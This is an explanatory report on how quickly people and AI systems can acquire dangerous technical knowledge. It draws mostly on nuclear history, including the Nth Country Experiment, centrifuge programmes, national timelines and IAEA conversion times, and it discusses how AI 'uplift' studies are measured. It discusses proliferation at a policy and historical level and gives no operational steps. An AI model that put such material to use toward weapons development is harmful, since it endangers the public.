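# How fast humans and AI systems can acquire dangerous technical knowledge

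## What does it mean to acquire dangerous technical knowledge, and how is the speed measured?

Dangerous technical knowledge is knowledge that lets people build or operate something capable of mass harm, such as a nuclear weapon, an engineered pathogen, a nerve agent, or software that shuts down a power grid. Nearly all of it has peaceful uses. Pesticide chemists and nerve-agent chemists begin with the same textbooks, and the technology that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Governments therefore seldom try to ban the knowledge itself. They control materials and equipment, keep some designs secret, and rely on the time an outsider would need to learn the rest.

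The time needed to acquire dangerous technical knowledge used to depend on schools, laboratories, foreign training and sometimes spies. AI systems have added another route, so we also need to ask how quickly the systems themselves become capable in a dangerous field and how much time they save the people who use them. Answering either question requires defining what counts as having the knowledge, and people define it in several ways.

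### Fissile material and enrichment

Uranium enrichment is the usual example of dangerous technical knowledge because of how nuclear weapons work. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. Only fissile materials can sustain such a reaction fast enough to explode, and in practice that means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2007), a group of arms-control experts, calls these two the essential ingredients of all nuclear weapons, and its *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008) ranks producing them as the most difficult step in making one. Neither can be mined ready for use. Plutonium comes from irradiating uranium in a reactor, while uranium for a weapon has to be mined, processed and then enriched, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains.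 Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in weight), and only a small part of the mixture sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of that part.

Enrichment gets most of the attention because its peaceful and military forms are so similar. Both use the same materials, processes and technologies, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, points out, so a country can openly build an enrichment plant and train its staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting that aim to detect a state diverting material to weapons.

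A person with every relevant skill but no fissile material cannot make a nuclear weapon, so any estimate of learning time has to name the actor. A skilled engineer who already has refined material has much less to learn, because somebody else has done the hardest step. A low-resource actor, meaning a person or group without refined material, specialised equipment, experienced staff or a state's protection, has to do every step, and much of that work is not learning. A low-resource actor may still be well trained, like a physicist working alone in a garage, and a novice (a person with little or no training in the field) may have a national laboratory at hand, like a new recruit to a state programme.

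### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Only some of what an engineer knows is written down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called the unwritten part tacit knowledge. The reference article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces his best-known remark, "we can know more than we can tell", to his book *The Tacit Dimension*. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may even have an entirely wrong idea of how she does it. Polanyi saw the same thing in intellectual work. A medical student can learn every listed symptom of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student has practised applying it at the bedside.

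The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued from the historical record and designers' recollections that knowledge residing in people, and not in words, equations or diagrams, is crucial to nuclear weapons development. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store, copy and hand it over without meeting. Tacit knowledge, or know-how, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so it spreads poorly through documents alone. People get it by practice or from someone who already has it. In a newspaper essay on the same research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi asked readers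 to imagine someone with extensive "book knowledge" of science who attempts a delicate experiment from written instructions. That person fails at first and then learns, if at all, slowly and painfully.

The brackets in their definition blur the difference between knowledge that nobody has written down and knowledge that cannot be fully put into words. Carrigan gives an example of the first kind from Iran, whose engineers had plenty of information about building centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. A significant number of the machines destroyed themselves, and it took the engineers some time to find out that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that unbalanced them. Carrigan estimates that Iran probably lost weeks of work as well as the machines. Once somebody had found the cause, it could be explained in one short sentence.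 Balancing on a bicycle is an example of the second kind. Polanyi thought that close study of a skill could identify some of its component movements but would always remain incomplete, because the learner must still discover the knack of putting them together.

AI systems that learn mainly from recorded material can pick up a lesson as soon as someone records it, but they have a harder time learning a skill that nobody can describe.

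The need for tacit knowledge can also change over time. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, and users now only need to learn to operate the machine. Dennis concludes that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often early on, spend more and take longer, but probably won't stop for that reason. If Dennis is right, a lack of tacit knowledge mostly causes delay, so the time should be measured with some care.

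### Four senses of acquiring knowledge

If a newspaper reports that somebody "has acquired the knowledge to enrich uranium", it could mean several things. The person may understand enrichment and be able to explain it and answer questions about it unaided. The person may be able to enrich uranium. The person may only have access to a library, an experienced colleague or an AI model that will supply each answer on request. Or a machine may be able to answer the questions or carry out some of the steps, whether or not any human has learned anything.

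People often have access to technical knowledge, an understanding of it, or the ability to use it without having all three. A physics graduate may understand a process that she could not operate, for example, and a technician may run equipment for years with a shaky grasp of the theory. Access is lost when the source is removed, but understanding remains. A written exam measures understanding, while measuring ability requires having someone perform the task, and measuring access requires having them perform it with the source at hand. For AI systems, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that they often score against human experts.

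In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that any study of whether AI helps people do harm should test people alone, the AI system alone, and people working with the system. The people tested alone still have web search and ordinary reference works, because a real wrongdoer would have them too. Their scores therefore measure what people can do with internet access, and are weak evidence of what they know from memory.

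### How a language model comes to have knowledge

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, developers run huge amounts of text (and for many models images, audio and video) through the model and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In the process, the numbers come to encode much of the information in the text. In a further stage, post-training, developers use examples, graded answers and practice problems to adjust the model so that it follows instructions and solves tasks instead of merely continuing a passage. After release, the numbers ordinarily stay fixed, and the model computes each reply from them and from whatever the user or a connected tool, such as a search engine, has just provided.

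An AI system can also spend more computation on a hard question by working through intermediate steps before it replies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and this extra computation, and less from model size alone.

Speed means something different for AI systems than for people, because each person has to learn a subject from the beginning, while a model is trained once and every copy has the result. Researchers can measure a model's speed in calendar time rather than hours of study. They can record the time between a model that fails a test and a later one that passes it, or between a model that matches a novice's score and one that matches an expert's. That time depends partly on what developers choose to train on and when they release their models, so it doesn't only reflect how hard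 the subject is.

### Acquisition time

For people, the useful measure of speed is acquisition time, which is the time from starting to learn a domain until the learner can perform a stated task in it. This measure is meaningful only if the task, the starting point and the test of success are specified.

Take "learning enrichment" again. If the task is to pass a university examination on the theory, the learner is one student and the test is a mark. If the task is to design a machine that works, the learner is more likely a team, and the test is a prototype that runs. Running a plant is different again, since nobody does it alone. The learner is an organisation, with operators, maintenance crews and managers who each hold a part of the know-how, and success means keeping the whole thing going. Someone could quote three very different durations for these three tasks and be right every time.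 (None of them includes the time to obtain the materials or put up the buildings.)

Dennis reports that the American weapons laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable and creative weapons designer. This figure is better specified because it has a defined starting point and task, though not an exact test. Training a school-leaver would take longer, but we can't tell from Dennis's figure how much longer.

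People classed as novices can start with different levels of education. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, set a minimum and a maximum education for non-experts in each of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. In the nuclear field, there was no minimum, and the maximum was two courses in nuclear science. Results for "non-experts" in different fields therefore describe somewhat different people.

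How a test defines success matters just as much. One lucky success in ten tries is enough for some purposes but not for others, and a test that ends at the first success will give a much shorter time than one that requires reliable repetition.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than with the next best source, usually the internet. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, Gupta and colleagues define it as the gain attributable to the model relative to public tools alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, counted any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK government's AI institute meant help to bad actors in causing real-world harm. OpenAI, which rarely used the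 term, meant the improvement from one model version to the next. This last sense measures the model's own performance, not people's, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

Vaccaro and colleagues put the idea into a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A U of 1 means that the AI made no difference. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices complete a task with the internet, 30 in 100 complete it with the internet and an AI model, and the model working alone completes it 80 times in 100. Then U is 30 ÷ 10, or 3. A second ratio, for synergy, divides the performance of people with AI by that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. Here it is 30 ÷ 80, or about 0.4. The novices improved a lot but still did far worse than the model alone, so a model's own score can be a poor guide to how well its users will do.

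The ratio, U, has two weaknesses. It is the same whether successes rise from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 or from 20 in 100 to all 100. It also becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has made an incapable person capable, but it may instead result from a small sample. If one novice in ten would succeed unaided, a comparison group of five has a 59% chance of containing no successes.

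The results also depend on the baseline, which changes over time. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had all run trials of this kind. Shifting user baselines were among the difficulties the practitioners reported, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. People in the comparison group may secretly use AI. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so limiting people to the internet no longer guarantees that they avoid AI. Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by giving their comparison group a traditional search engine. This keeps the comparison clean, but the group resembles fewer and fewer real people.

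Studies of uplift also differ in whether they test written plans or practical work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, distinguish knowledge-based uplift from what they call real uplift. Knowledge-based uplift shows up in better answers or better written plans. Real uplift occurs when an AI system raises an untrained person's practical skill enough to perform a complex technical task competently. They tested for real uplift by asking ten laboratory employees who had never done bench work in biology to carry out a common, harmless procedure. Half had the internet, and the other half had the internet plus OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The AI group finished somewhat more often, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. Gupta and colleagues had experts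 grade written plans. Their definition of uplift covers planning or executing, but a graded plan is evidence only about planning.

Romero-Severson and colleagues add that uplift is hard to define until a study describes the actor, including their motives and resources. For a lone person with little skill and poor supplies, the right measure might be whether they finish the procedure, while for a more ambitious actor it might be how much they produce.

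## How long have people taken to learn nuclear technology?

The United States began its nuclear weapons project in 1942 and tested a weapon in July 1945. No country has done it faster, and the Americans had nobody to learn from. But Dennis points out that the project drew on decades of practical skill in experimental physics and chemistry, and that many of the physicists had taught themselves electronics as radio amateurs. Even with that background, some of them badly underestimated the work, telling younger colleagues that little would remain to do once they had enough raw material.

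Every nuclear weapons programme after the Manhattan Project had the advantage of knowing that a weapon was possible. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off" (Burr 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). By the early 1960s American officials wanted to find out how much more an outsider would need to know to build one. Analysts called the unknown next nuclear state the "Nth country", and in 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

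### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran an experiment to find out. It hired two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a "credible" nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield, using only unclassified literature. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified records, has compiled the fullest account.

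None of the three had worked on anything close to weapons: Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn solids, and Selden liquid helium. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), a report that censors have mostly blacked out, Dobson and Pipkorn worked on the project half-time and Selden full-time. By December 1966 the team had put in about three person-years, almost half of it on the final report and other documentation. The design itself therefore took somewhat more than one and a half person-years, spread over about two and a half calendar years. The laboratory had expected the project to take one year. "It was incredible how we kept underestimating the time", one of the designers told the officials they briefed afterwards.

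The laboratory tried to avoid giving the three physicists clues. They could question an overseeing committee only in writing, because facial expressions might have revealed something. The committee also decided never to volunteer information. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, compared its answers to those of a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without telling the tourist that he is driving the wrong way. But the laboratory's staff ran calculations and experiments for the physicists on request, within the limits of the open literature. The physicists received the results but had no access to the computer codes. A person working alone would not have had this help.

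The experiment also left out most of what a real programme does. Frank told his audiences that the laboratory had ignored "the first major technical problem", producing the nuclear material, and had also excluded engineering and fabrication. According to an appendix to the laboratory's summary report, running the plants to make the material would have cost about $10 million a year at the time, including the salaries of several hundred people. The three person-years therefore cover only one part of the job, done on paper by people who already had doctorates in physics.

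Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test, and the committee held a small party for them with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Dobson remembered Frank telling them that their device "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Journalists later took the result at face value. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) states in its summary that three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge designed a working atom bomb.

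The laboratory's own reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were less comfortable with the design. Most of their critique is censored, but the historian of nuclear secrecy Wellerstein (2012) collected the legible fragments in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. Livermore's detailed calculations, which used codes the three physicists didn't have, didn't match the team's predictions, and Eby and Germain judged that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They also noticed that the team had picked the more difficult of two approaches partly because it was more interesting. The team admitted that it could have finished a simpler design much sooner. Eby and Germain wrote that the choice was logical for a scientist, but that a government in a hurry might well choose differently.

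Wellerstein concluded that nobody had shown the design to be a success, and that people who cite it as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design go beyond the evidence. Records released since then weaken the first conclusion. Frank called the experiment successful in the briefings of 1967 and 1968, so the laboratory held that view at the time, and Dobson's memory is no longer the only evidence for it. The second conclusion still looks largely right, because every number behind the word "successful" is blacked out, and "the same order of magnitude" leaves room for a yield several times smaller. The device would most likely have exploded, but its designers had no good way of knowing how large the explosion would be.

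Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same. He said the laboratory selected strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The result therefore applies to very able, well-supported physicists who were new to weapons design.

### Programmes that had the documents

In the same briefings, Frank mentioned a common postwar belief that the secret of the bomb could be carried to another country on a few sheets of paper. He thought most technical people would disagree. The Soviet Union received far more than a few sheets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed its plans to Moscow, and he was not the only source. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of excerpts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, includes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, refers to about 3,000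 pages of newly acquired material. Soon after the war, a physicist who joined the Soviet atomic espionage department found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

Even with ten thousand pages obtained through espionage, the Soviet Union needed four years from 1945 to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Dennis explains that it had to build an entire nuclear industry and reinvent working practices that the Americans had already developed. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in their essay in The Independent, add that the papers did not solve all the problems of bomb design and that Soviet engineers had to develop the skills themselves. The case is good evidence that documents do not replace practice. The papers may still have been valuable, but it is hard to tell how many months they saved, because the country was in ruins and nobody knows how long the same people would have taken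 without them.

Britain had experienced people as well as papers. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the first weapons, and Fuchs worked for the British after the war. An American law of 1946 then cut Britain off from further help. The British tried to copy the weapon that the Americans had tested in 1945, but ran into many practical problems and ended with a significantly different design. They tested it in 1952, six years after they had started. Money and post-war shortages presumably account for part of the delay, so it can't all be attributed to missing know-how either.

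The closest thing to a controlled comparison took place inside the United States. When the government founded Livermore as a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge and to the same country's money, materials and industry. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to destroy the tower that held the device. Dennis attributes the failures partly to missing tacit knowledge. He also says that the newcomers wanted to make completely different weapons from those of Los Alamos, using unfamiliar materials and techniques. If they had copied an existing weapon, they might have succeeded the first time, but they lacked the judgment to tell which departures from a known design were safe. In 1964, the same laboratory asked three beginners to work without a known design.

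### Ten years to train a designer

Dennis estimates that a weapon designer needs roughly ten years of training to judge how a seemingly minor change will affect a weapon, far longer than the Nth Country physicists spent. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 designers at that level. That figure leaves out the machinists and assemblers, who had skills of their own.

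The figures of ten years and three person-years are compatible because they measure different tasks. The beginners produced a single design on paper and couldn't say with confidence how well it would perform. The experienced designers had to predict how many different designs would behave, and they learned from tests when their predictions were wrong. Much of the decade presumably went into waiting for test results. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests checked the predictions of the designers' computer programs, and a designer often accepted a result within 25 per cent of the prediction.

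How long an apprenticeship takes also depends on whether experienced designers remain to teach. After the United States stopped nuclear testing, the remaining scientists had to train their successors on simulations. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes design teams so unsure of their ageing weapons that a decision to use a new glue could frighten them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design stopped altogether and no new generation learned from the old one, a country that started again would have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons, even with the archives intact.

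### Enrichment programmes

Uranium enrichment is a separate task that many industrialized countries have learned. Progress was slow at first, and the Manhattan Project abandoned centrifuges because they kept breaking down. The Soviet Union did better after the war with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. Tacit knowledge usually spreads through people, and one of these scientists, Gernot Zippe, brought it to the United States. He briefed American officials in 1957 after his release, and from 1958 to 1960 he reproduced the Soviet machine in a small laboratory at the University of Virginia.

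The American Atomic Energy Commission then paid Union Carbide to build on that design, in part to learn how easily other countries could do it. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes the project, drawing on the work of Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the centrifuge, learned to make all its parts and ran a group of centrifuges together, which took less than 19 person-years. But the team belonged to a large industrial company and began with a working design.

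In 1960 and 1964, Union Carbide also estimated how long other countries would take. Its 1964 study separated countries that had some technical knowledge of the American work from those that had none.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (such as Germany or Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
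| Intermediate (such as Israel or Brazil) | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial (such as Cuba or Egypt) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | not possible | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

These forecasts are rough, as the jump from five years to eight in the first row shows. They are still interesting because few people have tried to quantify the value of knowledge alone. The contractors expected it to save an industrial country three years out of eight and an intermediate country two out of nine. They expected a non-industrial country to gain nothing from knowledge without advisers and equipment.

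*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British studies. Kemp concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls can block. According to Jenkins's review of the article, thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and several of the others could have. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said the centrifuge came within reach in the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing tools surpassed what was needed to build it.

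The figure of thirteen out of twenty covers only states that succeeded, so it is of little use for judging how many tried and failed. Kemp's interview provides some evidence on failures. He had studied 21 programmes and spoken to technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, and he named only one or two states, Libya and possibly Iraq, whose own institutions seemed to have held them back. His claim also concerns a basic machine. Jenkins notes that Kemp thinks export controls still slow a state down, because it must develop the technology and find the faults itself, and can keep it from building high-performance machines.

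### Why later weapons programmes took longer

If nuclear technology has become easier, weapons programmes should have become faster, and many people assumed that they had. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society with the will and the money could have a weapon in less than three years. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans checked this assumption against the record of 17 states that had made a definite decision to build a nuclear weapon. He counted the years from that decision to the first successful test, the deployment of an untested weapon, or the day the state gave up.

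| State | Year of decision | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | success |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | success |
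| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 by 2011 | unresolved in 2012 |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | abandoned |

Hymans reports that successful projects took about seven years on average before 1970 and about 17 years afterwards. His own figures average 7.6 and 17.3 years, so both claims hold, though the first would normally be rounded to eight. The comparison is fragile because the later average rests on only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. The shortest, South Africa's, was faster than every early project except the American and Soviet ones. Without the longest, North Korea's, the later average drops to 11.5 years.

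The evidence for a fall in the success rate is stronger. All seven early projects succeeded, but only three of the nine later ones with a known outcome did. If the six abandoned projects were spread at random among the sixteen, the chance that none would be among the first seven is about 1 per cent. However, some governments abandoned their projects because they changed their minds or gave in to pressure from abroad, rather than because their engineers had failed, and the table doesn't show which ones. Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable", though he adds that other researchers' lists show the same trend.

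Hymans considers the usual explanations for why later nuclear weapons projects took longer. Inexperience doesn't fit, because most of the later states had already run a research reactor when they decided to build a weapon, and the first three had not. Poverty doesn't fit either, because Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the states that failed had a considerably higher average income at the start than those that succeeded. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nearly all states have renounced nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, about when the slowdown began, but Hymans argues that its inspections and export controls remained weak until the early 1990s.

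Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, attributes the pace of nuclear weapons programmes to how they are managed. Designing a weapon takes many skilled people who tell one another the truth about what isn't working, and he thinks they do so only where political leaders leave technical decisions to them. He gives the example of Mahdi Obeidi, who led Iraq's centrifuge team. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who controlled the programme, asked Obeidi how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so. He said one year and was given 45 days. His team rushed to finish a costly rotor, which cracked on its first run. After about ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

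China is the case Hymans uses on the other side. It was poor and isolated, but the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, protected his scientists from political interference, and the first test came in 1964, three years ahead of schedule. (A review of the book published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) gives the Chinese effort about half a decade where Hymans counts nine years. Different starting points probably account for the gap, and the same uncertainty hangs over every row of the table.)

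Kemp and Hymans mostly don't contradict each other, because they study different things. Kemp asks whether a state can develop one machine. Hymans times everything from a leader's decision to an explosion, including the years it takes to build plants and produce material, so his timelines cover much more than acquiring the knowledge. Hymans also grants that in purely technical terms the bomb may be easier to build than it used to be, and Kemp says the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme.

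Kemp and Hymans do disagree about how many states this stops. Kemp expects it to hold back "a small subset" of future attempts, whereas most of the recent attempts on Hymans's list failed. The difference probably comes from which states tried. Kemp's sample includes Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a weapon. Well-run states like these mostly stopped wanting nuclear weapons after 1970, and Hymans writes that the bomb now appeals only to a few leaders who are "paranoid and power-mad". Such leaders are also the most likely to give an engineer a 45-day deadline. The later projects may therefore have been slow because of the kind of government that still started them, even as the learning itself became easier. If so, seventeen years is a poor forecast for a competent state that decides it wants the bomb.

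## How does the time differ between a skilled engineer with refined material and a low-resource actor?

The ten states on Hymans's list that built a nuclear weapon took between three and 29 years. According to official planning estimates, an organisation that already has refined material, working plants and every other part of a weapon might need only days or weeks for the main remaining step. No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. Because these times cover very different amounts of work, they only make sense alongside a list of what each actor still lacks.

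### What each actor lacks

Besides knowledge, an actor may lack practical skill, fissile material, equipment, money, an organisation that can sustain a long project, or the freedom to work unnoticed.

An actor with one resource can sometimes use it to make up for lacking another. Money, for example, can buy equipment and hire skilled people. In the early years of the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, physicists often couldn't build one from the published papers alone. Dennis recounts how Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist of the 1930s, ensured success in Washington by bringing in a graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented the machine.

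Money is much less useful for getting fissile material, because so few parties have any. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) concluded that states control almost all nuclear weapons, weapons-usable material and design expertise. A terrorist group would therefore need a state to help it, lose control of its stocks, or collapse.

Secrecy gets harder to keep the longer a project lasts. Iran's centrifuge programme had been running in secret for more than 15 years when the government confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two plants, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A state can hide work for that long because it controls its own territory and police. A low-resource actor works more slowly, so it would have to hide for longer, and without that protection.

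### The IAEA's conversion times

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to decide how often to inspect a country's nuclear stocks. Yearly inspections would be too infrequent if a government could turn diverted material into weapon parts within two weeks. The IAEA therefore publishes estimates of "conversion time", which the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the time required to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive.

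The IAEA's estimate depends on the form of the material. It is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for the same materials in chemical compounds, mixtures or scrap, and one to three months if they are still inside used reactor fuel. For natural uranium, and for uranium enriched only to lower levels, it is three to twelve months, roughly nine to fifty times as long as for the most refined material.

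These numbers are so small because the IAEA assumes that all the conversion and manufacturing facilities exist, that the staff have tested their processes on harmless substitutes, and that all the non-nuclear parts are already made, assembled and tested. It also leaves out the time to transport the material, assemble the device, and do anything afterwards. Inspectors have good reason to plan for the best-prepared opponent, but the IAEA isn't predicting how long any real country would take.

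The estimates are therefore a lower bound for a skilled actor. An engineer who has refined material but no plant, tested process or colleagues would need longer, and we can't tell from any historical case how much longer. The assumption that these are already in place matters most for natural uranium. A state that can turn it into weapon components within a year must already own an enrichment plant, and many of the states on Hymans's list spent years building one. A low-resource actor without such a plant can't start the conversion, so the twelve-month estimate doesn't apply to it.

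A state that already has a running centrifuge plant needs very little further learning, because its staff acquired most of the relevant skill openly while making reactor fuel. Wood and colleagues argue that such a state could switch the plant from peaceful to military use before diplomacy had time to work. Inspectors can only raise the alarm, and other governments then have to intervene.

The combinations of skill, material and money give four rough types of actor:

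| Actor | What it has | What it lacks | Time on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with material | Refined material, trained staff, working plants | Only the final steps | 7 days to 3 weeks for conversion alone (IAEA estimate) |
| Skilled, without material | Trained staff and usually a state's backing | Fissile material and the plants to make it | 3 to 29 years for the ten states that succeeded |
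| Unskilled, with money | Funds and purchased equipment | Experienced people, the judgment to use what it buys, and usually material | Libya gave up after 33 years |
| Unskilled, without money | Published information | Nearly everything else | No known success, so no duration |

Real actors don't fit neatly into these types. Several of the successful states began with little experience and hired or trained the people they needed. A lone physicist without state support has skill but is otherwise close to the bottom of the table.

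### Pakistan, Iraq and Iran

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, he copied centrifuge blueprints for Pakistan. Wood and colleagues describe how he later went home and used the designs and his European contacts to build the plant that produced the material for Pakistan's first bomb. He also had experience working inside a functioning programme.

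Pakistan also reportedly received help with the weapon itself. Dennis, relying on news reports, writes that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two. Although this would in principle have moved Pakistan into the top row of the table, Dennis judges that it had a "minimal effect" on the programme's speed, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the weapon and reinvent the know-how behind the Chinese design.

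By Hymans's count, which runs from 1972 to 1990, Pakistan needed about eight more years after the reported gift. The IAEA estimates that converting highly enriched uranium takes at most three weeks. Most of the difference presumably comes from what the IAEA assumes is already in place. But the eight years may also overstate the learning time, because a government can have political reasons to wait before it tests or deploys a weapon, and Pakistan may have been able to build one well before 1990. Dennis doesn't say how he measured the effect of the gift, and the reports of it may be wrong, so the case is suggestive at best.

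Iraq and Iran are a closer comparison, because both got their centrifuge work going in 1987. Iraq's programme floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped the Iraqis build a modified version of an old Urenco design. They tested it just before the war of January 1991, about three and a half years after they began. Khan had offered Iraq his designs too, but the Iraqis suspected a trap and declined.

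Iran bought from Khan and received its first blueprints and components in 1987. It later acknowledged a limited number of tests with small amounts of uranium gas in 1999 and 2002, the first about twelve years after the purchase. It began testing its first complete group of linked machines only in April 2006.

Hiring people instead of buying documents and parts may explain some of the near-decade that Iraq appears to have saved, which would fit what Dennis says about cyclotrons. But the tests may not have been equivalent, and Iraq was also in a great hurry. Even with the German engineers, the programme ended without any weapons-grade uranium.

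Outsiders have misjudged these differences in skill before. Dennis writes that intelligence agencies apparently expected Iraq to start where other states had left off, and didn't realise that it was repeating methods from the Manhattan Project. Anyone who estimates an actor's timetable from published science, without knowing what its staff can do, is likely to make the same mistake.

### Libya and Aum Shinrikyo

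Libya had money and a willing seller in Khan, who apparently promised it a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, ready to switch on. Dennis finds it "entirely unclear" who in Libya could have used it. Muammar Qaddafi, the country's ruler, had already bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Dennis argues that even if the whole system had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a weapon.

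An unskilled buyer also has trouble judging what it has bought. Dennis suggests that an unscrupulous seller might pass off slightly defective equipment on such customers. Skilled staff would notice a bad part when it arrived, while unskilled staff might spend months looking for a fault in their own work.

Libya's case doesn't prove that money can never buy the ability, because the programme ended before anyone found out whether Libyan engineers would eventually have learned to use the equipment. Wood and colleagues report that Britain and the United States persuaded Qaddafi to dismantle the programme, and that most of the equipment went to the United States. However, by Hymans's count the project had already lasted 33 years.

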